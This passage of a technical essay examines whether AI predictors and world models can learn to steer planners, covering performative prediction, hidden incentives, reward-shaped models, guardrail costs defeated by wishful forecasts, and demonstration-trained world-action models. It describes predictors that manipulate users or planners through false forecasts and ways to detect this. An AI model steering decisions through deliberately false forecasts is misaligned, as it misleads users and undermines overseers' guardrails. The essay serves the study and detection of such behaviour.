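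The second sum can reward even small misreports. Suppose that with honest forecasts the planner takes A 90% of the time, and that each percentage point cut from A's forecast lowers that share by one point. Honest forecasts have an expected error of 0.225 in use. Lowering the forecast for A from 0.6 to 0.55 reduces the planner's use of A to 85% and the expected error to about 0.220. The misreport adds 0.05² to the error on A, but the shift towards B reduces the expected error by more. A procedure that followed both sums would keep the forecast below 0.6. Training on records moves it back up, because most of the records are still of A.

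Hudson tested what happens when training follows both sums. The experiment used eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly generated network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated user chose actions at random, with a higher chance of choosing those with higher forecast value. Hudson deliberately included each forecast's effect on the user's choice in the training calculation.

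Without a countermeasure, the models became more accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at which point the user's results stopped improving. When a forecast for an action was already wrong, training more strongly favored keeping the user away from that action, which made the problem worse over time. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving.

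Another experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Removing the part of the training calculation that ran through the user's choice reduced the steering, and Hudson compares this to training on historical data. Zero-sum scoring of two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced it faster and further. These experiments show that networks can learn to steer when training follows the reward for steering, but not that ordinary training would follow it, because Hudson had to deliberately add the part that ran through the user's choice.

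### Stability and optimality

Research on performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it predicts, makes the same distinction in more general terms. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that result from using a predictor with parameters θ, and ℓ for its error on one example z. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

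A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk (PR), which is its error on the data that results from its own use. It is performatively stable if no other parameters would have a lower error on that same data. The search for an optimal predictor tests each candidate on the data that candidate would produce, while the test for stability compares all candidates on the data produced by the predictor already in use.

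A delivery robot approaching a person at a kerb illustrates the difference. The robot slows down in proportion to r, its forecast probability that the person will step out, and people step out more often in front of a slow robot. Suppose the true probability that the person steps out is 0.2 + 0.5r.

| Forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
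| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

If engineers start with a forecast of 0.8 and repeatedly collect data and retrain, the forecast will fall to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.45, and so on towards 0.4. A forecast of 0.4 is stable because it matches the actual rate at which people step out, so retraining doesn't change it. The optimal forecast is 0, which keeps the robot at full speed and discourages people from stepping out. It has the lowest error even though one person in five still steps in front of the robot.

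Perdomo and colleagues call this cycle of deployment and retraining repeated risk minimisation. They prove that it converges quickly to a stable predictor if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (like a bowl with a single lowest point) and the data change little enough when the predictor changes. If any of these conditions fails, the cycle may not converge. In the robot example, if the true probability rose by more than one percentage point for each percentage point added to the forecast, every round of retraining would move the forecast further from the balance point.

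Stability and optimality do not imply each other. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note that research had concentrated on stable predictors, which can be far from optimal when judged by performative risk, a predictor's expected error in use. They developed methods for minimising this risk directly. Someone who only wants low error in use may want these methods, but in the delivery robot example they would train the predictor to keep the robot at full speed.

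Later work still treats stability and optimality as separate targets. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses repeated retraining to find a stable classifier, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the two as unrelated in general. So a developer who only retrains on new data isn't optimizing for the reward from steering, even though the forecasts influence that data.

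Conditioning on actions removes some of this influence. If the delivery robot's predictor receives the robot's speed as an input, it can make separate forecasts of what people do in front of a fast robot and a slow one, and neither probability depends on what it forecasts. The forecasts can still affect which speed the planner picks, so the problem with A and B remains.

Hudson warns that if actions are described vaguely, a forecast can again influence the outcome of the chosen action as well as the choice itself. A professor who asks only which restaurant to visit may order a cheaper meal after seeing a forecast that she won't enjoy her lunch. Similarly, if a robot's records list only "drive on" and not the speed, the forecast can alter the outcome of an action that the predictor treats as fixed.

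### False forecasts that nothing rewarded

A stable predictor can also be badly wrong. If poor early data lead it to forecast 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the planner always takes B, so retraining never corrects the forecast for A, as with the robot trapped between positions 4 and 5. The same false forecast had a lower error in the earlier example, but here it results from poor data and not from a reward.

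If the predictor overestimates B, a planner that always takes the action with the best forecast will try B, and the records will correct the error. But if the predictor underestimates A, the planner will avoid A and the error will remain. For example, a predictor that bases its forecasts on past success rates will give A a probability of zero if A fails on its first three attempts. That happens 6.4% of the time, and the planner may then never return to A. Over many actions, the remaining errors would mostly be underestimates, and an observer might think the predictor was trying to keep the robot away from certain places.

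An engineer could tell the two explanations apart by making the robot try A often enough to correct its forecast for A, then letting it choose again. The corrected forecast would stay near 0.6 if the planner had only preserved an old error, but would fall again if training rewarded the error. The engineer would need to repeat the test several times, because another run of bad luck could also lower the forecast.

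### Data that are already fixed

In his parable of the Predict-O-Matic, Abram Demski explores the fear that a machine built to make predictions on any subject would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers part of this fear by arguing that most training described as predictive is actually "postdictive", because the answer already exists when the network guesses it. When the language model GPT-3 learned to guess the next word of a text, someone had usually written that word years before. The guess could not change the word, so training gave manipulative guesses no advantage.

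This also applies to many robots that learn during use. The robot acts, stores the old state, the action and the new state, and later trains its predictor on these records. During training, the predictor makes a fresh forecast, and training compares it with the stored new state. An earlier forecast may have led the planner to choose that action, and so affected which records exist, but training does not reward the forecast for that effect.

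Byrnes gives an example in which fixed data still lead to self-fulfilling forecasts. People secretly watch a model's share-price predictions and act on them. Prices often rise after the model predicts a fall but seldom fall after it predicts a rise, so ordinary training gradually trains it never to predict a fall. One of his remedies is to give the model people's responses to its predictions as input. An action-conditioned predictor already has the robot's action as an input, but it may not have the reactions of people who can see its forecasts.

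### Selection among whole predictors

Fixed data no longer protects against rewarding steering when developers choose among complete predictors by their error in use, which is why LawZero's requirement forbids choosing them this way. Suppose a company tested the honest predictor and the one that forecasts 0.05 for A, using 100 decisions for each. The honest predictor's average error would be about 0.24 and the other's about 0.09, so the company would almost certainly keep the one with the false forecast.

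A predictor with such a convenient error may never appear by chance, but selection could build up the error gradually. In the example of the planner that responded smoothly to forecasts, lowering A's forecast by 0.05 reduced the error score from 0.225 to about 0.220. Detecting such a small difference would take several thousand decisions per predictor. An automated process that ran many copies, kept the best and varied them slightly could detect it and lower the forecast further.

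*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own predictions or behaviour. The paper's example is a recommender system judged by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can predict more accurately by learning more about its users, which its developers intend, or by changing who uses it or what they like, which its developers do not intend.

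Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent. A recommender trained to predict clicks might not exploit the opportunity to change its users as long as its training procedure stays the same. If engineers then change the algorithm or its training, they can reveal the incentive, and the system may start to exploit it even though its stated objective has not changed. The researchers therefore propose managing incentives directly, so that developers could discourage all strategies that rely on manipulating users, including ones they had not thought of.

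Hudson cites this work for the danger from population-based training, in which developers train many networks and repeatedly replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Even if each network learns only from fixed records, the replacement step compares their results in use. Hudson adds that economic competition creates a similar pressure. Customers who prefer the predictor that seems most accurate may choose one that steers them towards predictable decisions, even though its maker did not intend this.

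Hudson lists other ways a predictor could come to steer, none of which need a training step to pass through the outcome. A predictor might contain an inner search that compares possible forecasts by their expected scores. It might learn accuracy as a general aim from historical data, then pursue that aim differently once it can influence the outcome. Developers might also create powerful predictors by some method other than gradual adjustment. Hudson's experiments did not test any of these possibilities.

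Developers could test directly for steering in a world model that learns while a robot uses it. They could keep separate records of randomly chosen actions and use them to check the forecasts for actions the planner avoids. Pessimism about those actions would not be enough to show steering, since a planner that always takes the best-looking action produces it anyway. A stronger sign would be that predictors chosen for their accuracy in use are most pessimistic about actions that are good but hard to predict, while predictors chosen for their accuracy on the separate records are not.

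## Training that puts goals or action choice into the predictor

Arguments that a predictor has no goals mostly assume that it learns only to forecast and that something else chooses the actions. Many working systems don't fit this assumption neatly. Some train the predictor partly on reward, most learn from recordings of people pursuing goals, and a growing number use one network both to forecast and to act. In all of these cases the predictor picks up information about goals, but whether it also acquires a goal depends on how training uses that information.

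### Learning to predict reward

MuZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by searching through a model it also learned. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the systems that plan without reconstructing what they observe. The model turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no set meaning. Given a hidden state and a possible move, it returns the next hidden state and a reward. For each hidden state, it also returns a forecast of the total reward from there on, called the value, and a probability for each move, called the policy.

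In training, the model follows the moves of a recorded game, and its error at each step has three parts:

error = reward error + value error + policy error

The reward error compares the predicted reward with the one the program received. The value error compares the predicted value with the rewards that followed, plus an estimate of later rewards. The policy error compares the predicted move probabilities with how often the program's search tried each move. No term in the sum compares a hidden state with a later picture of the board, so the model can drop any detail that doesn't help predict rewards, values or moves.

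A model of this kind aims at value equivalence. It is value-equivalent to the real environment if both give the same answer whenever someone uses them to update an estimate of value. For a chosen set of policies π and value functions v, the two must agree in every state on

Σ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s' | s, a) × v(s') ]

where r is the reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. If the set of policies and value functions is small, a model can satisfy this with probabilities p that are quite different from the real ones. MuZero's training pushes towards value equivalence without guaranteeing it.

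Suppose the corridor robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching position 8, and the floor at 7 is sometimes wet, which doesn't affect its movement. From 7, a step right earns 1 and a step left leads to 6, whether the floor is wet or dry. The expression above is therefore the same for the wet and dry states, and a value-equivalent model may treat them as one state. If an engineer later adds a penalty of 100 for standing on a wet floor, the real values of the two states differ, but a model that treats them as one can't distinguish them.

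The reward has shaped what this model keeps track of, but that makes it selective without giving it a goal. A nautical chart shows water depth and leaves out inland villages because of what sailors want, yet it doesn't show which voyage to take. Similarly, training on rewards that the program received penalises forecasts that are too high or too low, so it doesn't push the model towards forecasting high rewards.

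A model trained on rewards at 8 may lack information that another goal requires, whereas the simple corridor predictor could be used to plan a trip to 8 or to 2. Training on rewards also makes agency harder to test. If a tester moved the reward and retrained the model, its forecasts would change, but this might only mean that it now tracked different things.

MuZero's policy output, by contrast, learns to copy the moves that the search favored. The search favored moves that led to reward, so training puts a goal into the policy output, as it did with the reactive corridor robot. Deleting the policy output from the finished network would not undo its effect on the hidden state, which learned to carry the information that the policy output used.

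Dreamer keeps prediction and action choice further apart. Its world model learns to predict observations and rewards, and a separate policy then trains on trajectories that the world model generates. The policy's training signal does not update the world model. In a comparison of published designs, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) lists Dreamer among those that do not use the error from choosing actions to train the encoder.

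Dreamer is trained to predict observations, so it should be more likely than MuZero to represent a puddle that changes the picture, though this isn't guaranteed. Hegde and colleagues trained their own version of Dreamer on scenes with moving objects that were irrelevant to the task. A linear readout of the model's internal state recovered 81% of the variation in those objects' positions in one task, but 7% or less in three others.

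### Cost gradients in LeCun's design

LeCun proposes to train the world model on its forecast errors, but critics doubt that the model would stay separate from the cost throughout training. If the cost signal that guides his planner also adjusted the world model, the effect would depend on which state the cost was scoring.

Suppose engineers add to the predictor's squared error a small share, λ, of the cost of its own forecast. The floor at 7 is wet, and the guardrail cost is 100 there and falls evenly to zero one position away on either side. A robot at 6 steps right and arrives at 7. If d is the distance between the forecast and 7, the training error for d between 0 and 1 is

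d² + λ × 100 × (1 − d)

| Weight on the cost (λ) | Forecast with the lowest error | Cost that the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 or 7.5 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 6 or 8 | 0 |

A weight of 2% is enough to make the predictor forecast that a step right from 6 never ends on the wet floor. The guardrail then stops working, although nobody has changed it. This is wishful forecasting rather than goal-directed behaviour, because the predictor favours forecasts of pleasant states regardless of where the robot ends up.

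The result is different if the predictor is trained on the penalty for what actually happened after the planner used its forecasts. The predictor can then lower that penalty by steering the planner. It could falsely forecast that a step right from 6 leads back to 5, and the planner would keep the robot off the wet floor. If someone moved the wet patch to position 3 and training continued, the false forecasts would move there too. False forecasts that follow an outcome in this way meet the definition of goal-directedness, at least if one counts the training process as part of the system. LawZero's requirement also forbids this kind of training.

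In LeCun's 2026 slides, reinforcement learning can adjust the world model when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. If the adjustment moves the forecast towards the state the robot observed, it is ordinary error correction on situations the planner chose. If it rewards forecasts for leading to successful plans, it trains the world model to steer the planner. The first, harmless reading fits the slides' wording better, because the trigger is a failed prediction.

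Engineers can deliberately stop action errors from adjusting the predictor. *LEON* (2026), a design for robot policies, feeds the predictor's forecast into the network that produces actions, but detaches that forecast when calculating the action error. The error therefore cannot flow back through the forecast to the predictor, which learns from its own errors. Detaching blocks only this path, so if the two networks shared an encoder, for example, it would still learn from the errors of both.

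### What an action reveals about the person who chose it

Recordings of purposeful behaviour can mislead a predictor even when its training includes no reward or cost. Suppose a company records human drivers at a junction where a parked van blocks the car's camera but not the driver's view. In 10% of approaches, a pedestrian is about to step out. Drivers brake in 90% of those cases and in 5% of the others. In 1,000 approaches, that gives:

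| | Driver brakes | Driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 90 | 10 |
| No pedestrian | 45 | 855 |

Of the 135 approaches in which the driver braked, 90 had a pedestrian, so

p(pedestrian | brake) = 90 / 135 ≈ 67%

p(pedestrian | drive on) = 10 / 865 ≈ 1.2%

p(pedestrian | do(brake)) = p(pedestrian | do(drive on)) = 10%

The 67% is correct for the drivers, whose braking is good evidence of what they saw. But a planner has only the camera's view, so its choice to brake is no evidence that a pedestrian is behind the van, and braking doesn't cause one to be there.

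The 1.2% forecast is the more dangerous one because it can lead the planner to drive on when the car should brake. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 to hitting a pedestrian and 5 to braking. Suppose also that braking always prevents a collision and that driving on always causes one if someone is there. The real expected penalty for driving on is 10, so the car should brake. With the learned forecast, that penalty appears to be about 1.2, so the planner drives on. The forecast is low because the predictor has learned that drivers who keep going have usually seen an empty road, though an observer might suspect it of hiding pedestrians.

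In *Shaking the Foundations*, Pedro Ortega and colleagues (2021) describe errors of this kind as delusions, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world. They propose treating the model's actions as interventions instead. They also show that a network can learn to treat actions as evidence if it is trained with factual error signals, or as interventions if it is trained with counterfactual ones.

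Including random actions in the data helps only partly. If a coin toss decided whether to brake in a fifth of the approaches, braking would still raise the forecast of a pedestrian to 39%, and driving on would lower it to 2.3%, because purposeful drivers would still account for most of the records. The random approaches would have to come from a simulator, since no one could run this experiment on a real street. Labelling the random records solves the problem, because the planner can then request every forecast with the label switched on and get 10% for both actions.

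Another solution is to record everything the driver could see. If the predictor's input includes the pedestrian, the driver's braking adds no information about whether one is there. This is easier with robot arms than with cars, although an operator standing beside the arm may still see around a box that blocks the camera.

### Data that teach too little

A predictor can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the action. *UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) reports this in a small simulated system with a hidden velocity. Its predictor adds two terms, one that moves the state forward regardless of the action and one that is multiplied by the action. During training on recorded trajectories, the action term shrank to 3% of the size of the other. According to the paper, the recorded future already contains the action's effect, so the predictor could match it without using the action as an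 input.

The researchers then restarted the simulator from the same states with newly drawn actions and trained the predictor on the results. The two parts became about equal in size. The retrained predictor correctly predicted whether the hidden velocity would be positive five steps later in 77% of cases, and in 64% when given the wrong actions. A more conventional network trained on the same counterfactual results scored 53% with either the right or the wrong actions, the same as if it had always given the more common answer. Better data therefore don't guarantee that a network will use the action.

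Purposeful data also affect how well an encoder represents the state. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies an encoder trained to give related observations similar summaries and to make those summaries follow a bell curve in every direction. The paper proves that the encoder recovers the variables behind the observations, such as the angles of a robot's joints, up to a linear transformation. The proof covers worlds that change by fixed rules with added noise, and among these the result holds only if the variables themselves follow a bell curve.

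The joint angles of an arm that keeps reaching for the same shelf look nothing like a bell curve. Tech Times reports that the researchers tested this with a simulated two-joint arm. The encoder's summaries explained about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, but never more than half when the data came from a policy trained to reach goals.

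The policy kept the arm in a small region, so the encoder learned too little about the rest, but this doesn't mean that the encoder absorbed the policy's goal. The gap can still affect a planner that uses the encoder's summaries to measure its distance from a goal image. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) concludes from the theorem that distances between summaries have physical meaning only if the training data cover the possible states broadly enough.

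Even in the ideal case, guardrails are hard to specify. A follow-up, *DSReg* (2026), points out that the encoder recovers the variables only up to a rotation, so each number in the summary may mix several of them. A goal image still works because rotation preserves distances. For example, if the shoulder and elbow are 3 and 4 units from their targets, a rotation of 45 degrees turns those gaps into −0.7 and 4.9, but the total distance is still 5. However, a penalty on the elbow angle alone won't work until someone finds which combination of the new numbers represents the elbow.

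### One network for forecasts and actions

Some recent systems give up the separation altogether. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) defines a world-action model as one that takes past observations and an instruction and jointly predicts the future states and the actions. For a single step and without the instruction, the output is p(s', a | s), the probability that a robot in state s takes action a and ends up in s'. The rules of probability split this into two factors:

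p(s', a | s) = p(a | s) × p(s' | s, a)

The factor p(a | s) is a policy, and p(s' | s, a) is an action-conditioned predictor. Suppose the recorded operators of the corridor robot were usually heading to 8, so at 5 they chose to step right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the wheels slip one time in ten.

| Action | Next position | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| right | 6 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
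| right | 5 (slip) | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| left | 4 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| left | 5 (slip) | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The 0.8 comes from the operators' goal and the 0.9 from the wheels. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80, the total for a step right, recovers the 0.9. If the operators had been heading for 2, every number in the table would be different, but the same division would still give 0.9.

The division fails if the operators always stepped right. The joint probabilities for a step left are then zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so the network's forecast for a step left depends on how it generalises from other positions. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate analysis which finds that demonstrations alone may not identify the consequences of actions that the demonstrators' behaviour doesn't cover. The division also gives only what tends to follow when an operator chooses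 an action. If the operators could see more than the camera, the result has the same flaw as the 67% at the junction.

One can also split the joint probability the other way round:

p(s', a | s) = p(s' | s) × p(a | s, s')

In this version, the network first forecasts the future without knowing the action, then uses an inverse model to infer which action would lead to that future. The operators' goal is part of the forecast, which gives position 6 a probability of 72% mainly because the operators wanted to go that way. A robot that acts to make such forecasts come true pursues the operators' goal, although no part of it scores outcomes.

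### LeWAM

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained a small world-action model of about 17 million parameters. An encoder summarises each camera frame. One branch forecasts the summary five steps ahead from recent summaries and the actions taken. The other branch starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a sequence of actions like those in the recordings. Training minimises

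error = forecast error + action error + 0.04 × spread penalty

where the spread penalty stops the encoder from making the forecasts trivially easy by giving every frame the same summary.

Fu and colleagues give the goal image only to the action branch and prevent the forecasting branch from reading it. The branches are less separate in training, because the forecasting error and the action error both adjust the encoder. The action branch also reads intermediate results that the forecasting branch computes from recent frames, so the action error adjusts some of the forecasting branch's parameters. After each pass through the data, the researchers checked the model on held-out recordings and kept the version with the lowest action error, so they selected for good imitation rather than accurate forecasts.

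To see how this changed the summaries, they trained linear readouts on them and on the summaries from LeWorldModel, which is trained only to forecast. The table shows the fraction of the variation each readout explained.

| Task | Next actions, LeWorldModel | Next actions, LeWAM | Objects, LeWorldModel | Objects, LeWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cube | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
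| Scene | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Puzzle | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

In all four tasks, LeWAM's summary of the present contains more information about what the demonstrator was about to do. Its information about objects rose in one task, fell in two and stayed the same in the fourth. This again looks like selective focus, now on the demonstrator's choice of action.

LeWAM's forecasting branch still works by itself, so learning to imitate didn't ruin the predictor. Fu and colleagues removed the action output and let a standard planner search through actions using only the forecasts. On Cube, a simulated task of moving a block, LeWAM succeeded 86.0% of the time and LeWorldModel 63.8%. On Push-T, LeWorldModel did better, with 92.4% to LeWAM's 84.0%. But a small bias towards whatever the demonstrators usually achieved might not show up in these success rates.

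When both branches are used, the action branch suggests plans and the planner improves them by calculating backwards through the forecasts. Across ten simulated tasks, the combination reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with its usual planner. Imitation seems to account for most of the success. On four of the tasks, the action branch alone succeeded 86.7% of the time, and planning raised this to 91.5%. Each goal was a later frame from a recorded trajectory, usually 25 steps on, so the recorded behaviour had reached it. The experiments don't show how the system would do with a goal that no demonstrator had pursued, where imitated habits could get in the way.

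When the action branch receives a goal image, a user can still change the goal by changing the image. Fu and colleagues also trained versions without a goal image, for tasks such as stacking rolls of tape with a real arm. In these versions, the goal exists only in the parameters, as it did in the reactive corridor robot, and changing it would take new demonstrations. They acted without planning and succeeded in 33.3% of trials on the real arm, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, a common imitation method, and 28.9% for π0.5.

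A model trained by imitation can copy preferences that have nothing to do with reaching the goal. In another experiment, half the demonstrations went through an upper door and half through a lower one, and LeWAM's action branch used both routes. If nearly all the demonstrations had gone through the upper door, the robot would probably use that door more often too, even if the lower route were equally good.

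Hegde and colleagues use the name LeWAM for a different model, which mixes the jobs more thoroughly. A single network learns to forecast, to reconstruct an earlier frame from later ones, to infer actions and to choose them. The researchers select the job by choosing which inputs to hide. No part of the network is used only for forecasting, so an engineer can request a forecast but cannot extract the predictor as a separate component.

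In their tests, this model ignored the irrelevant moving objects on Push-T and kept more information about the robot and the block than a forecast-only model did (0.81 against 0.54). A planner that searched freely through actions did badly on their small sets of human demonstrations, apparently because it exploited forecast errors. The researchers improved the results by limiting the search to actions that the policy part would produce. This guards against strange plans like the ones that scored best in the earlier example of 1,000 plans, but it also limits the robot to actions resembling the demonstrators', whatever goal it receives.

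### OpenWAM and tests of the forecasting part

OpenWAM, built at Stanford by Yu and colleagues, has 5 billion parameters for video and 2 billion for actions. The team first trained the video part on more than 10,000 hours of robot and human video without action labels, then added the actions. The same design can generate the video first, the actions first, or both together, with or without exchanging information between the two.

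On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, all four versions succeeded in 96.8% to 98.6% of trials. The version without any exchange scored 98.0%, so it is hard to credit the success to the robot's forecasts of what its actions would do. The video part may help mainly by teaching the network useful features during training. A high score on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a world-action model predicts consequences well.

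To test prediction directly, Yu and colleagues trained separate forward models, which forecast the video from the current view, the arm's state and a sequence of actions. They withheld the instruction and everything that happened earlier. They chose 160 situations in the simulator and ran 16 different action sequences from each, which gave 2,560 actual outcomes. A forecast counted as correct if it was closer to the outcome of its own actions than to any of the other 15. Random guessing would score about 6%.

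| Training data | Correct among 2 outcomes | Correct among 16 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 68.3% | 21.1% |
| Alternative actions only | 93.6% | 71.3% |
| Both | 91.8% | 67.7% |

The alternative actions came from restarting the simulator at points in the demonstrations and acting differently from there. These actions didn't have to complete the task, and training used no label for success. A model trained only on demonstrations could seldom tell which of 16 outcomes would happen, a serious weakness in a predictor meant to compare actions. Training on both the demonstrations and the alternative actions made forecasts slightly worse on this test than training on the alternative actions alone.

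The team ran a similar experiment on inverse models, which infer actions from a predicted video. Some received only the current state and the video, while others also received the instruction and the history. The team then froze these models and combined them with video predictors adapted to four new tasks.

| What the inverse model sees | Training data | Success on original tasks | Success on new tasks |
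|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, history and video | Demonstrations | 97.8% | 44.5% |
| Instruction, history and video | Both | 92.2% | 47.0% |
| Current state and video | Demonstrations | 25.8% | 21.5% |
| Current state and video | Alternative actions | 90.6% | 84.5% |
| Current state and video | Both | 94.4% | 84.0% |

When the inverse model was given the instruction and history, it did very well on familiar tasks but much worse on new ones, even with the broader data. The version trained on demonstrations never succeeded on two of the new tasks, both of which involved turning on a stove and placing a frying pan on it. The model had probably learned, in part, what demonstrators do under a given instruction, and so relied less on the video. Without the instruction, it had to rely on the video, and it learned how to do so from the alternative actions.

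These results support separating the parts, but the team trained the models separately, so the results don't show that an equally good predictor can be extracted from a network that learned everything at once. Yu and colleagues did train one network to choose actions, infer them and forecast their results, but they have not shown that it matches the specialised versions in every role. Their forecasts also cover only short periods, and they tested the forward and inverse models in simulation.

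The factorisation suggests a way to test whether imitated goals affect a combined network's forecasts. A tester keeps the starting view and the actions the same and changes only the instruction, for example from "put the cup on the shelf" to "leave the cup on the table". The physical result of a fixed movement doesn't depend on the instruction, so the forecast shouldn't either. If the cup ends up on the shelf more often in forecasts made under the first instruction, the network may be mixing what the demonstrators wanted with what the movement would do. The difference could also have another cause, such as the instruction revealing something about the scene that the camera missed. To rule that out, the tester could run the movement in a simulator and compare the forecasts with the outcome.

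Such a test requires a forecasting part that engineers can still query, and some designs discard it. In *PreWAM* (2026), a forecasting branch helps train a network that also learns to act, but the deployed robot runs without that branch. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that some recent systems get most of their benefit from learning to predict during training, rather than from predicting outcomes when they act. Without the forecasting branch, only a policy remains, and it makes no forecasts that LeCun's guardrail costs or LawZero's checks on proposed actions could use.
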